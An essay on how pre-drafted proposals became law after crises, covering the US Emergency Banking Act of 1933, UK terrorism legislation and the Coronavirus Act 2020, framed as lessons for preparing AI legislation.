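# Laws Drafted Before a Crisis and Enacted After It: Historical Cases and What They Suggest for AI

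## How prepared proposals become law after a crisis

Governments often respond to a crisis with a law, plan or document that somebody wrote before it. In March 1933, with every bank in the United States closed, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. One of its five titles came from a finished draft that Francis Awalt, the acting head of the office that supervised national banks, had kept locked away because there was no chance of getting it enacted. Awalt recalled in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969) that the Act included the whole draft.

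Similar things have happened after financial panics, terrorist attacks, an oil spill, a mass shooting and a pandemic. The pattern now interests people who expect artificial intelligence to cause a crisis and want suitable legislation ready when it does. But it is hard to establish how much difference readiness made in the earlier cases, because governments have so many old proposals on file that almost any new law will resemble one of them.

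### The forms a prepared proposal takes

A prepared proposal is a bill, clause, plan or recommendation that existed in writing before a crisis and that a government took up afterward. These proposals differ mainly in how much work remains to be done once the crisis begins.

A finished draft, like Awalt's, is already in legal language, so a legislator can introduce it with small changes. A bill that failed earlier is also in legal language, and everyone involved already knows who opposed it and over which clauses. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had this kind of history, since it took the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez to end a long deadlock in Congress (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*).

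An internal plan or memo may contain draft clauses or only outline what a department would like to do, and outsiders seldom see one before it is used. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 after the Guildford and Birmingham bombings. The law professor Clive Walker later told a House of Lords Constitution Committee inquiry that the Home Office had since admitted to drawing up contingency plans in 1973 (*Fast-track Legislation*, 2009). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the same inquiry there was a suspicion that the Home Office keeps clauses ready for such occasions, but said it could not prove this.

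A commission's recommendation, by contrast, is public from the start and endorsed by its members by name, but someone else usually has to draft the law. In early 2001, for example, a US commission recommended a new homeland security agency, months before the September 11 attacks led Congress to create a department.

The remaining form is the standing instrument, a power already in law or a document already drafted. Officials can use it in an emergency without a new vote, although legislation may follow. In 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, three days before Congress passed any new law.

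One text can take several of these forms in turn. A commission's recommendation may become a bill, the bill may fail, and its sponsor may keep the text for a later attempt.

### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The usual account of how old proposals suddenly become law comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision come and go largely independently of one another. People work out solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or enlarging a unit (Kingdon, excerpted on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page), and often nobody has asked for those solutions. A solution can therefore exist first,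 while its backers wait for a problem that suits it, whereas in the textbook order officials notice a problem, devise an answer and then vote on it.

Kingdon described government as three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials think need action. Officials learn of these from indicators, which are statistics that track a condition over time, and from feedback on existing programmes. Both are easy to ignore, and Kingdon thought that most problems need a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience to get attention.

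In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts develop proposals by trying out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. Kingdon compared this to a primeval soup, in which ideas collide and combine but only a few survive. Advocates float an idea, introduce a bill, amend it after hostile reactions and float it again until the people whose support they need are used to it. Kingdon called this "softening up", and it can take years. Awalt's locked-up draft went through almost none of it, so softening up seems unnecessary, at least when legislators are frightened enough.

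The politics stream covers which party controls the government, what organised interests want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

The three streams usually run separately. A policy window is the short period when they join and a proposal that was politically impossible can pass. According to the summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window opens when officials recognise a new problem, when the government changes hands, or when the national mood shifts. It closes when the problem appears to be fixed, when the crisis passes or key people leave, or when nobody can settle on a single alternative. Preparation ought to matter most in the last case. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* draws on Kingdon's work to point out that attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can work out a feasible solution from scratch.

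Someone has to attach a prepared proposal to whatever problem is current. Kingdon calls the people and groups who do this, after promoting a proposal over years, policy entrepreneurs. He wrote that they wait in and around government "with their solutions at hand". Their skill is persuading busy people that the proposal answers the problem, though the fit may be loose.

Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, observes that the flexible concepts that make Kingdon's account popular also let most scholars apply it superficially. After the event, one can describe nearly any new law as three streams meeting in a window, and if the bill failed, one can say that the window was closed. Kingdon's terms are useful for describing what happened in a given case, but they do not show that the prepared proposal affected the outcome.

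### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem, but he used it loosely. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents first published in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract or whether any change will follow. He has since described their effects as much more contingent than his early work suggested.

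Some well-known crises do not meet this definition. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not, because it was not geographically confined and was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts. The banking crisis of 1933 was not sudden either. It followed years of bank failures, including 2,290 in 1931 by Awalt's figures. Governments passed emergency laws in both cases, so a slow crisis can evidently open a policy window too, and it gives officials more time to prepare.

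### From text to statute in Washington and London

Even during a crisis, a proposal has to get through a legislature, and the American and British legislatures slow it down at different points.

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill in the US Congress. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings with outside witnesses and then a markup, a meeting where members vote on changes to the text. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. Any bill not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again, which is one reason so many old bills are available when a crisis comes.

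The bill then goes to a floor vote, a vote of the whole chamber. The House can act quickly under a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to forty minutes and bars floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill, so a minority can filibuster to delay or prevent the final vote. Ending a filibuster usually takes several days and the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. If no senator objects, however, the Senate can set aside its ordinary procedures by unanimous consent, so frightened senators can pass a bill within hours.

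Both chambers must agree to an identical text. Sometimes they appoint a conference committee of members from each chamber to write a compromise, which neither chamber can amend. *Considering Legislation on the House Floor* (Rybicki, 2025) reports that the chambers now more often send amendments back and forth until their versions match. Either way, members can add or remove a clause very late. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

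A British bill goes through five stages in the House of Commons and again in the House of Lords: a formal first reading, a second reading on the principle, a committee stage for detailed amendment, a report stage for further changes, and a third reading. The normal timetable leaves two weeks between publication and second reading in the Commons, with further gaps after that. A fast-track bill goes through the same stages with shorter gaps or none, in rare cases within one day. The government controls the timetable in the Commons because its majority can pass a motion limiting debate. It has no such control in the Lords, where fast-tracking needs the peers' agreement, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*.

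Parliament rarely withholds that agreement when a government pleads urgency. Eric Metcalfe of the legal charity JUSTICE told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that he knew of no case in twenty or thirty years in which Parliament had refused a request to fast-track a bill. Most of the more than thirty fast-tracked bills on the committee's list had little to do with disasters. Many corrected an error in an earlier law or responded to a court ruling, and the largest group concerned the Northern Ireland peace process.

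"Fast-track passage" here means enactment in days or weeks, in either Britain or the United States, with committee stages, debate or amendment cut short. A ready draft probably helps in different ways in the two countries. A British government with a majority can usually get its votes, so in an emergency the constraint may be producing a competent draft. Ministers told the Lords inquiry that fast-track bills put huge demands on the small corps of lawyers who write them. In Washington, drafts are plentiful, and the difficulty is more often getting 60 senators and both chambers to agree on one.

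### Three questions to ask of each case

Judging whether a prepared proposal mattered requires knowing what existed before the crisis and in what form, what survived into the enacted text, and what would probably have happened without the proposal. A dated document can settle what existed. Establishing what survived requires comparing the texts clause by clause or relying on the drafters' accounts. What would have happened otherwise is always a matter of judgement, and advocates of preparation are most tempted to skip this question.

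The contingency plans of 1973 probably sped up the 1974 terrorism Act by only days or weeks. Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired senior civil servant, told the Lords committee that the slow route would have meant a committee of inquiry reporting in late 1975 and perhaps a statute by 1977 or 1978, but that the national mood ruled this out. The difference of about three years therefore came from skipping deliberation, not from having plans ready. Without the plans, the Home Office would very likely have written some bill in a hurry anyway.

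Preparing a proposal before a crisis can affect the speed of legislation or its content, and the two effects need to be kept apart. It affects speed when much the same law would have passed later, and content when the law includes something it would otherwise have lacked or omits something a fresh draft would have included. After the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland in August 1998, the British government recalled Parliament and passed a terrorism law in two days. The prime minister, Tony Blair, told the Commons that the government was also using the recall to enact long-held plans for a new offence of conspiring to commit crimes abroad. Parliament would surely have passed something that week anyway, but the old plans changed what it contained. Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, called the addition a disgrace. Pilling was more relaxed about it, arguing that the measure was not especially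 controversial and that a place in the normal legislative programme is hard to get.

A prepared draft's effects on a law's content can also last much longer than its effects on timing. Passing the 1974 Act a few weeks sooner would have mattered little by 1980, but according to Dickson, many of the "temporary" Act's provisions were still in force in 2009 because Parliament had moved them into the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. Walker blamed several of the Act's faults, including its restriction to Irish terrorism, on how it came about.

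The most common evidence that an old proposal influenced a new law is that the two say roughly the same thing, but this is weak evidence on its own. If Kingdon was right that new proposals mostly recombine existing elements, any competent drafter working in a crisis will use ideas that also appear in many older papers, whether or not the drafter has read them. The proposal and the law may both draw on the same earlier source, or the problem may leave so few sensible options that people who never met choose the same one. People also claim credit for a law once it is popular, which makes accounts of its origin less reliable. Awalt, for example, disputed the usual attribution of more than one measure in the 1933 Act.

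Some cases have better evidence. Long passages of the draft and the law may match word for word, or both may contain the same peculiar detail or mistake. A witness may also be able to say where the draft was kept, who retrieved it and who brought it to the meeting. Awalt's testimony is of this last kind and is unusually specific. But he was writing about his own draft twenty-five years later, so his account is worth checking against other participants' recollections and the text of the Act.

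## The Emergency Banking Act of 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state, after Henry Ford refused to join the rescue of a failing Detroit trust company. Frightened depositors in other states withdrew their money. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) reports that currency held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, more than 30 per cent, in the four weeks to 8 March. Many people asked for gold, which drained the reserves of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

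### The week of 2 to 9 March

The Federal Reserve Board met late on Thursday 2 March, with Awalt present, when President Herbert Hoover had less than two days left in office. Hoover had written to ask the Board's opinion on closing the country's banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that Congress had never repealed. His Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, told the meeting that Hoover would do it only if Franklin Roosevelt agreed to call Congress at once to pass emergency legislation. The attorney general had warned Hoover that the legal authority was "a mere shoe string". Roosevelt thought the authority was ample but would promise nothing before he took office. The two sides negotiated by telephone, mostly through William Woodin, Roosevelt's choice for the Treasury, who was in New York. Mills tried to reach Hoover at two in the morning, but Hoover had gone to bed.

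On Friday the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Chicago banks ordered about $100 million in gold from their own Reserve Bank, partly to keep it from going to New York. By that evening officials had prepared a proclamation for the president and a resolution for Congress, but the Senate adjourned and the deadlock continued. The Board's staff spent the night persuading state governors to close the banks instead. When Governor Pinchot of Pennsylvania did not answer his telephone or door, they sent a fire engine to wake him.

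None of this delay came from a lack of drafting. The power was on the statute book and the proclamation was written, but neither president would take responsibility for using it. Roosevelt finally signed a lightly amended version at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, closing all banks until the end of Thursday. (The text is in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933).)

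Mills had meanwhile started work on how to reopen the banks. On 4 March, inauguration day, he dictated an outline with Awalt and the Federal Reserve economist Emanuel Goldenweiser present, and sent it to Woodin's hotel. He proposed a national closure, followed by reopening in stages. Class A banks, which had enough liquid assets to meet every withdrawal, would open first, with all the currency they needed. Class B banks needed support, perhaps including government capital, and would follow once the public had seen class A banks pay out. Class C banks would open only after a reorganisation, if at all.

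Roosevelt's team held a large conference with bankers on 5 March, which agreed on nothing except the bank holiday. The next afternoon Mills asked Awalt whether the talks were making progress. Awalt said no, so Mills took a few people into his office to work out a definite plan, which they had by 2:30 a.m. on 7 March. The conference adopted it that day, and government lawyers turned it into a bill by the afternoon of 8 March.

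### Where each title came from

Title I approved what Roosevelt had already done under the 1917 Act and widened the power he had used. Awalt traced that power to 1918, when Milton Elliott, the Federal Reserve Board's counsel, thought some future government might want to stop gold from leaving the country. Elliott discussed how to allow for this with Walter Wyatt, a member of his staff, and an amendment to the 1917 Act included wording that a government could use to do so. Wyatt was the Board's general counsel by 1933 and remembered the wording. When a Board member asked him about a gold embargo in June 1932, the chairman, Eugene Meyer, suggested that he give his answer only orally. Meyer thought Hoover was so jittery that he might use the power if he learned from a memorandum that he had it.

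Elliott had been thinking of gold exports, however, and the law was a doubtful basis for closing every bank. The passage that Roosevelt quoted in his proclamation covered foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold and currency, but did not mention closing banks. Title I removed the doubt by letting the president use the power in wartime "or during any other period of national emergency declared by the President" and by expressly covering payments by banks. Another clause let the Treasury make people exchange their gold for other money, and a third barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from doing business without the Treasury's permission. Awalt does not trace either of these two clauses to an earlier draft.

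Title II, the Bank Conservation Act, was the draft that Awalt, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, had locked away. His office had been struggling to reorganise failed banks because existing law required every creditor and stockholder to agree, so a small minority could block a plan. With Wyatt's help, Awalt drafted a bill that borrowed a principle from bankruptcy law, under which a large majority can bind the rest. As enacted, a reorganisation needed the consent of creditors holding 75 per cent of the bank's liabilities, stockholders owning two-thirds of its stock, or both, depending on the plan. The Comptroller could also appoint a conservator to run a troubled bank and accept new deposits, which the bank had to keep separate from its old debts.

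The wording of the Act is consistent with Awalt's account. Title II reads like a separate bill inserted whole. It is the only title with its own name, and it has its own definitions and penalties. It never mentions an emergency.

Title III allowed national banks to issue preferred stock. Banks needed capital, but buyers of ordinary bank stock took on "double liability", meaning they could lose their investment and owe more if the bank failed. In March 1932, Franklin Fort, a Newark banker and former congressman, suggested to Hoover that banks issue preferred stock without this liability. Awalt's predecessor objected, fearing that yet another law to help banks would alarm the public. Fort tried again in January 1933, and this time Awalt and Mills supported him. Wyatt helped draft a bill, and Awalt put it in the safe.

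Soon afterwards a Chicago banker told Awalt that he could sell such stock if the law allowed it. Senator Carter Glass, the leading Democrat on banking, telephoned for the draft and received it, but did not introduce it. That version lacked a clause letting the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government's emergency lender, buy the stock. Awalt had wanted the corporation involved in January, but its directors were lukewarm. The drafters added the clause in March, and the corporation eventually invested $1.17 billion in 6,105 banks, according to Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism*. The Treasury bought into banks in much the same way in 2008.

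Title IV, on currency, was devised during the crisis. Mills first suggested that banks issue scrip, a temporary substitute for money. Goldenweiser pointed out that the Federal Reserve already had the machinery to supply real currency, and the group settled on letting banks borrow from it against almost any sound asset. Ordinary Federal Reserve notes required a 40 per cent gold reserve, and the New York Reserve Bank's had fallen to 24 per cent. The new notes required no gold. A Reserve Bank could issue them up to the full face value of government bonds, or up to 90 per cent of the estimated value of commercial paper. Woodin later told Roosevelt's adviser Raymond Moley that he had grasped the idea while playing his guitar, but Awalt wrote that Woodin had got it from Mills. Silber notes that newspapers at the time traced the idea to an emergency currency law of 1908.

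Title V provided $2 million to carry out the Act.

### Reopening the banks

Early on 8 March Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners for lists of banks by class. A lawyer spent the night sticking coloured pins into a map, which officials took to the White House in the morning. Roosevelt thought the map was great, but it showed that opening only the strongest banks would leave the country paralysed.

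Awalt was the only witness when the Senate banking committee met on 9 March. He estimated that he could open about 5,300 national banks with the law and 2,600 without it. Dighe gives the higher figure as 5,000. This was a forecast by an official who wanted the bill, but it is the best evidence of what the Act was expected to add. Awalt explained that the power to supply currency and buy stock would let officials open banks outside Mills's class A that were solvent but short of cash. So Titles III and IV accounted for most of the extra openings, while Title II was mainly for the banks that stayed shut.

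The sorting of sound banks from unsound ones was rough. On 11 March Roosevelt read Awalt a draft of the next evening's radio address, which promised that only sound banks would open. Awalt started to say that there might be some exceptions, but he stopped when Roosevelt snapped that they were going to open only sound banks. The Bank of America in California had more than $600 million in deposits, and an examiner had criticized it in a report the previous July. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank refused until two in the morning to approve its opening. The Treasury had insisted on the Reserve Banks' approval because a Reserve Bank that approved an opening would be obliged to lend if depositors ran.

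The first banks reopened on Monday 13 March, and people queued to put money in. By the end of the month the public had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion it had withdrawn. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34 per cent on 15 March, the first day of trading since the closure. The rise reflected almost two weeks of news, but Silber calculates that it was statistically significant even after allowing for this.

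Silber's explanation is that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. Under Title IV the Federal Reserve could supply unlimited currency, and on 11 March Roosevelt promised by telegram to ask Congress to cover any of the Reserve Banks' losses on emergency loans. The public did not know about the telegram, but newspapers reported bankers describing the Act as a moral guarantee of deposits. Silber doubts that the bank examinations mattered much, since only the financially naive could have believed that officials had checked thousands of banks in a week.

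Dighe replies that the public may well have been naive, and that even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the review. He thinks people needed to believe their banks were solvent, and that new notes could not persuade them of that. The changes in deposits and share prices are consistent with both accounts, because the currency, the review and Roosevelt's broadcast all came within days of each other. On either view, the measures that stopped the panic were mostly devised that week. The drafts in Awalt's safe helped more with the slower work of repairing weak banks, although reporters also took the preferred-stock clause as a sign that the government stood behind depositors.

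### Whether Hoover's men wrote it

*Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, Greene's article on the Federal Reserve's history website, states that Treasury staff prepared the legislation during Hoover's administration. Most of the people who prepared it were Treasury staff, but they did most of the work after Hoover left office. Titles II and III existed in draft before Roosevelt took office, but Mills's group worked out the currency plan on 6 and 7 March, and the lawyers wrote the bill after that.

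Roosevelt's team contributed little of the technical content. Wyatt recalled that it "apparently had no plans about the banking system", and Woodin deferred to the experts at the meetings he chaired. Wyatt and Awalt were both holdovers and might be expected to favour their own side, but Moley, who was Roosevelt's man, also praised the holdovers and brought Awalt's recollections to the attention of the journal that published them. Roosevelt's team decided to close the banks and summon Congress, and then won the public's trust. Adolf Berle, another Roosevelt adviser, sat in on the late-night session that settled the plan. The work seems to have been joint, as Awalt described, with Hoover's former officials doing most of the design.

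The old drafts probably affected the Act's content more than its timing. Without them, Roosevelt would still have asked for some banking law that week, and Titles I and IV could have passed alone. Wyatt would have had to write the rules on reorganisation and preferred stock from scratch in two days, or leave them for a later law, which might have followed soon. Congress filled another gap in the Act on 24 March by allowing the Federal Reserve to lend directly to state banks outside its system.

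### A law that few members had read

The House allowed forty minutes of debate and no amendments. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, said the bill was "not even in print" but urged his party not to object (Congressional Record, 1933). He said that "the house is burning down" and that the president says "this is the way to put out the fire." The Senate did not have enough copies for all its members. Huey Long of Louisiana complained that he had been trying "all night and all day" to find out what was in the bill. Peter Norbeck of South Dakota warned that framing important banking legislation in an hour was likely to get senators into trouble. The Senate passed the bill that evening by 73 votes to 7.

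Glass led the argument for passing the bill, although he disliked much of its text. In the Congressional Record, he calls its expansion of currency and credit "almost shocking". He also observed that, under an unwise administration, a senator who kept his salary in his pocket could go to prison for hoarding. He argued for passing it anyway because the bank holiday expired at midnight and Congress could correct any defects later. But Roosevelt extended the holiday by proclamation the same day, and no bank reopened under the plan until Monday. Congress could therefore probably have taken another day or two to read the bill, although this would have left the closure on doubtful legal footing a little longer.

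Thomas Gore of Oklahoma wanted the law to expire at the end of the session, so that Congress would have a reason to write a better one. Congress had set a similar limit on 25 February, when it gave the Comptroller powers over national banks that would lapse after six months, or twelve if the president extended them. The March Act restricted the new currency once the emergency ended, but it put no end date on the president's wider power over money and let him decide when to declare the emergency over.

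In 1973 a Senate committee pointed out that Roosevelt's emergency of March 1933 was still formally in force, because no president had ended it. Presidents had also used the widened power for purposes unrelated to bank runs, as when Lyndon Johnson restricted American companies' investment abroad in 1968. Congress set rules for declaring and ending emergencies in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The peacetime clause, which the House had debated for forty minutes in 1933, lasted until 1977, when Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act's power to wartime and passed a separate law for peacetime emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

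## The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020

The Coronavirus Act 2020 had more orderly origins than the Emergency Banking Act, which incorporated drafts that one official had kept in a safe. As part of a planned programme, British officials had nearly finished drafting a full bill for an influenza pandemic when COVID-19 arrived.

### From a drill to a bill

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a drill that tested the country's response to a severe influenza pandemic. One of its four main lessons was that ministers should consider relaxing some laws so that hospitals and other services could cope with the worst case. The Department of Health and Social Care and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, then led work on a free-standing bill. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit interrupted other parts of pandemic planning, but by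 21 January 2020 the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) had 22 clauses and seven schedules. The draft was nearly finished, with a few points still in square brackets and a gap for the name of the minister who would certify that the bill respected human rights.

On 5 February COBR, the committee that directs the government's response to emergencies, decided to plan an emergency bill for the new coronavirus. Two days later officials briefed the health secretary, Matt Hancock, on the influenza draft, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decision-making. Officials thought the laws needed for the new disease were not fundamentally different from those needed for influenza.

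Hammond and Sweeney (2020) confirmed in *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat paper dated 9 March, that the influenza draft had "formed the basis" of the new bill. Departments had reviewed measures they had earlier rejected and considered what else this virus might require. The government aimed for royal assent by 31 March, a few weeks before the expected peak. COBR agreed the bill's contents on 11 March, and the government introduced it on 19 March. MPs first debated it on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March.

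### The January draft and the Act

Every subject in the January draft except the early release of prisoners seems to reappear in the Act. The closest match is the emergency registration of health workers. The January draft covered nurses and "other health and care professionals", with a separate clause for pharmacists in Northern Ireland. Both provisions are in the Act, and they let regulators quickly register people who had recently retired or nearly finished training. The March bill added related measures, such as suspending pension rules that discouraged retired staff from returning. Officials had first considered changing those rules by regulation, but there was no time for the required public consultation.

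The January draft also had a clause and three schedules on mental health and mental capacity. The law normally requires two doctors' opinions before a hospital can detain someone for treatment. Under the Act, one opinion was enough if doctors were scarce, and some time limits could be extended or removed. Officials had considered such changes since at least 2011, when one proposal would have let unqualified staff stand in for approved mental health staff. The bill left that proposal out.

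On social care, the January draft dealt with councils' duties to assess people's needs and write care plans. In March the health department was still unsure about this part and recommended only that ministers consider including it. The worry was that councils short of staff would have to ration care, and that fear of being sued would make them delay rationing decisions until it was too late to make them well. The March outline still required councils to meet needs where failing to do so risked serious neglect or harm. The final version changed this minimum, requiring councils to meet a person's needs where not doing so would breach their human rights.

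One provision on deaths let a doctor who had not attended the patient sign the death certificate. Hammond and Sweeney identify it as an existing clause of the influenza bill. Another clause in the January draft removed the need for a second medical certificate before a cremation. Officials knew that critics might recall the Shipman Inquiry, which examined how a family doctor had been able to murder patients and certify their deaths. The March bill went further and proposed letting councils give orders to funeral directors, mortuaries and crematoria. About 600,000 people die in the UK in a normal year, and the worst case for Covid-19 was 520,000 extra deaths in 24 weeks.

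The January draft had no clause on detaining infectious people or banning gatherings; its closest provision was a power to close schools and nurseries. On 10 February, the government partly filled this gap with regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which let officials in England detain people who might be carrying the virus. Hammond and Sweeney conceded that these regulations contained minor inconsistencies because officials had drafted them at "extreme pace", and that a court might quash them. The March bill therefore repeated the powers in better form and extended them to the whole UK. It also let immigration officers hold a suspected carrier for up to three hours, or longer with a senior officer's approval. The power to stop gatherings and close premises was also new, and the March paper's assessment of its risks consists of an unfinished phrase and the words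 "low risk".

### Clauses from other drawers

Some of the additions had been written for other purposes. The environment department asked to include a clause from Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The clause let ministers demand information from food companies that refused to give it voluntarily. It suited the pandemic reasonably well because both a no-deal Brexit and a pandemic raised worries about disruption to supplies.

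The justice ministry supplied clauses on video court hearings from a Prisons and Courts Bill that officials had shared with the devolved governments in 2017. Members of Parliament and lawyers had objected to hearings in which everyone took part remotely, and the ministry expected to manage those objections more easily in an emergency. This resembles Kingdon's picture of advocates waiting with a solution, though the pandemic did give courts a good reason to keep people apart.

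Other additions had no obvious connection with influenza planning. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *The Coronavirus Act Analysis* (2020), the Act allowed the police to keep fingerprints and DNA profiles held for national security for up to six more months, in case staff shortages delayed reviews of whether to keep them. It also postponed local elections by a year. Another clause let the Treasury issue the directions that created the furlough scheme, under which the state paid much of the wages of people who could not work. The January draft's only clause on the Treasury covered who could sign its documents.

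### The lockdown came from an older law

On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home. The regulations that made this a legal duty took effect three days later. In England the government made them under the 1984 Act, although the Coronavirus Act was law by then. When COBR discussed tighter restrictions on 20 March, the bill had not yet passed, and the advice was to use the 1984 Act. The Coronavirus Act let ministers restrict events and close premises, but it contained no power designed for a general lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls the omission "notable", since Parliament was still considering the bill when Johnson announced the lockdown.

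The influenza bill's purpose helps explain the gap. Its drafters expected a large wave of illness that the country would have to get through, with perhaps a fifth of health staff off sick at once, so they wrote clauses to find more staff, reduce paperwork and handle more deaths. They did not plan for a government that would close most of society to stop the wave. The government could use the 1984 Act, a standing law with much broader wording, for that purpose within days.

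Northern Ireland's public health law, which dated from 1967, had no equivalent of the main powers in the 1984 Act, and Scotland's equivalents applied to international travel. The Coronavirus Act gave both governments the missing powers. The Inquiry reports that Scottish ministers made more than 120 instruments by an urgent procedure between March 2020 and February 2022, most of them connected with powers under the Act. The clauses granting these powers were not in the January draft either, but they had to be enacted through a bill, and one was already being prepared.

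### What the draft sped up

Clara Swinson, the senior health official who chaired the influenza programme's board, told the Inquiry that the earlier work played a key role in leaving enough time to pass the bill. She was describing her own programme, but the claim is plausible for the parts that carried over. Rules on detaining mental health patients or registering deaths differ between the UK's legal systems, and drafting them from scratch in February would have taken lawyers and officials away from other work. Without the draft, the government would probably still have passed an emergency law in March, though a shorter or worse one, and the lockdown in England would have started on the same day.

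The government did not start early, even though it had a nearly finished draft. Six weeks passed between COBR's decision to plan a bill and the bill's introduction. In February COBR assumed that the government would not need legislation before the end of March. The Inquiry found that this assumption fitted some of the modelling but underestimated how soon the government would need legal restrictions to slow the spread. Officials therefore had to rush to finish the bill in mid-March, which left little opportunity for consultation.

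The draft may also have made ministers less willing to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a standing law for many kinds of emergency. The Act lets ministers make regulations for the whole country without a prior vote. But Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days and can amend them, and they lapse after thirty days unless renewed. Ministers can use the Act only when existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent, and official guidance said they must fast-track a bill instead if they could. On 2 March COBR decided against using the Act because "there is still time to legislate".

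A half-prepared bill strengthened that argument, but it was probably not decisive, because officials expected about eight weeks before the peak, long enough to pass a bill written from scratch. Appearances also mattered. No government had ever used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act, and a briefing for Johnson warned that doing so would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed the government's business in the Commons, still preferred the 2004 Act. The Welsh secretary, Simon Hart, also preferred it in hindsight, and told the Inquiry that the choice not to use it was the decision he would most like to change. The leaders of the Scottish and Welsh governments disagreed, because the 2004 Act would have taken public health decisions out of their hands.

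### Eight councils and 311 wrongful charges

The power to relax social care duties came into force on 31 March 2020. A month later, Local Government Lawyer's *Eight councils have used Care Act ‘easements’ so far* reported that the health department had named eight councils: Birmingham, Coventry, Derbyshire, Middlesbrough, Solihull, Staffordshire, Sunderland and Warwickshire. Most had stopped doing full assessments and reviews, according to Community Care's *Eight councils have triggered Care Act duty moratorium*. Middlesbrough returned to its normal duties after a week. Local Government Lawyer's *Only two councils left using Care Act ‘easements’* soon listed just Solihull and Derbyshire, and lawyers had threatened to take Derbyshire to court over a lack of transparency. The power expired on 16 July 2021, according to the UK government's *Care Act easements*. This was eight months before the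 Act's two years were up.

Councils hardly used the clause that officials had considered among the most controversial, probably in part because the lockdown limited the wave of sickness it was written for. Bad publicity and the threat of litigation probably also deterred some. This low use does not show that the clause was useless, since a council facing collapse could have used it at once.

The Act's powers over infectious people were repeatedly misapplied in prosecutions. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases brought under the Act and found that every charge was wrong, because there was no evidence that the defendants were "potentially infectious", as Schedule 21 required (The Justice Gap's *CPS review finds all prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act unlawful*). The errors continued long after that review, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August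 2021* put the total at 295 cases, all wrongly charged, the vast majority by the police. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives a later figure of 311, again all wrong, including 53 convictions that had to be overturned.

By comparison, prosecutors found errors in 532 of the 2,607 cases brought under the coronavirus regulations, or about one in five. Some of these defendants had been charged in England under Welsh rules, or under rules that ministers had already repealed. The government amended one set of travel regulations 57 times, and police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect.

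The Act's record was worse, probably because officers mistook a narrow power over suspected carriers for a general lockdown offence. Two overlapping laws had come into force within a day or so of each other, under heavy publicity. More careful drafting of Schedule 21 might not have helped much, since its limit to potentially infectious people was clear enough for prosecutors to spot the mistake in every case. Earlier training and a single set of rules would have helped the police more.

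### Three days in Parliament

The government had planned for "9 days in Parliament", but the bill took three sitting days. The Inquiry accepts that the uncertainty of March 2020 might have justified fast-tracking the bill, but points out that ministers had rejected the 2004 Act partly on the grounds that Parliament should have a chance to examine the powers first. It suggests that using the 2004 Act as a stopgap would have left more time to examine the bill.

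The Department of Health and Social Care argued in September 2020 that it had needed to balance speed against accountability. It cited the Act's two-year sunset clause, a Commons vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers, a report to Parliament every two months and an annual debate. Ministers could also suspend many provisions and revive them if infections rose again. The January draft already had an expiry clause, so not all of these safeguards were concessions won in March. But Hammond and Sweeney describe the two-year limit as a way "to support the parliamentary handling", and they expected the opposition to ask for more safeguards. Officials in Northern Ireland wanted their new public health powers to have no end date, because the law there needed updating anyway.

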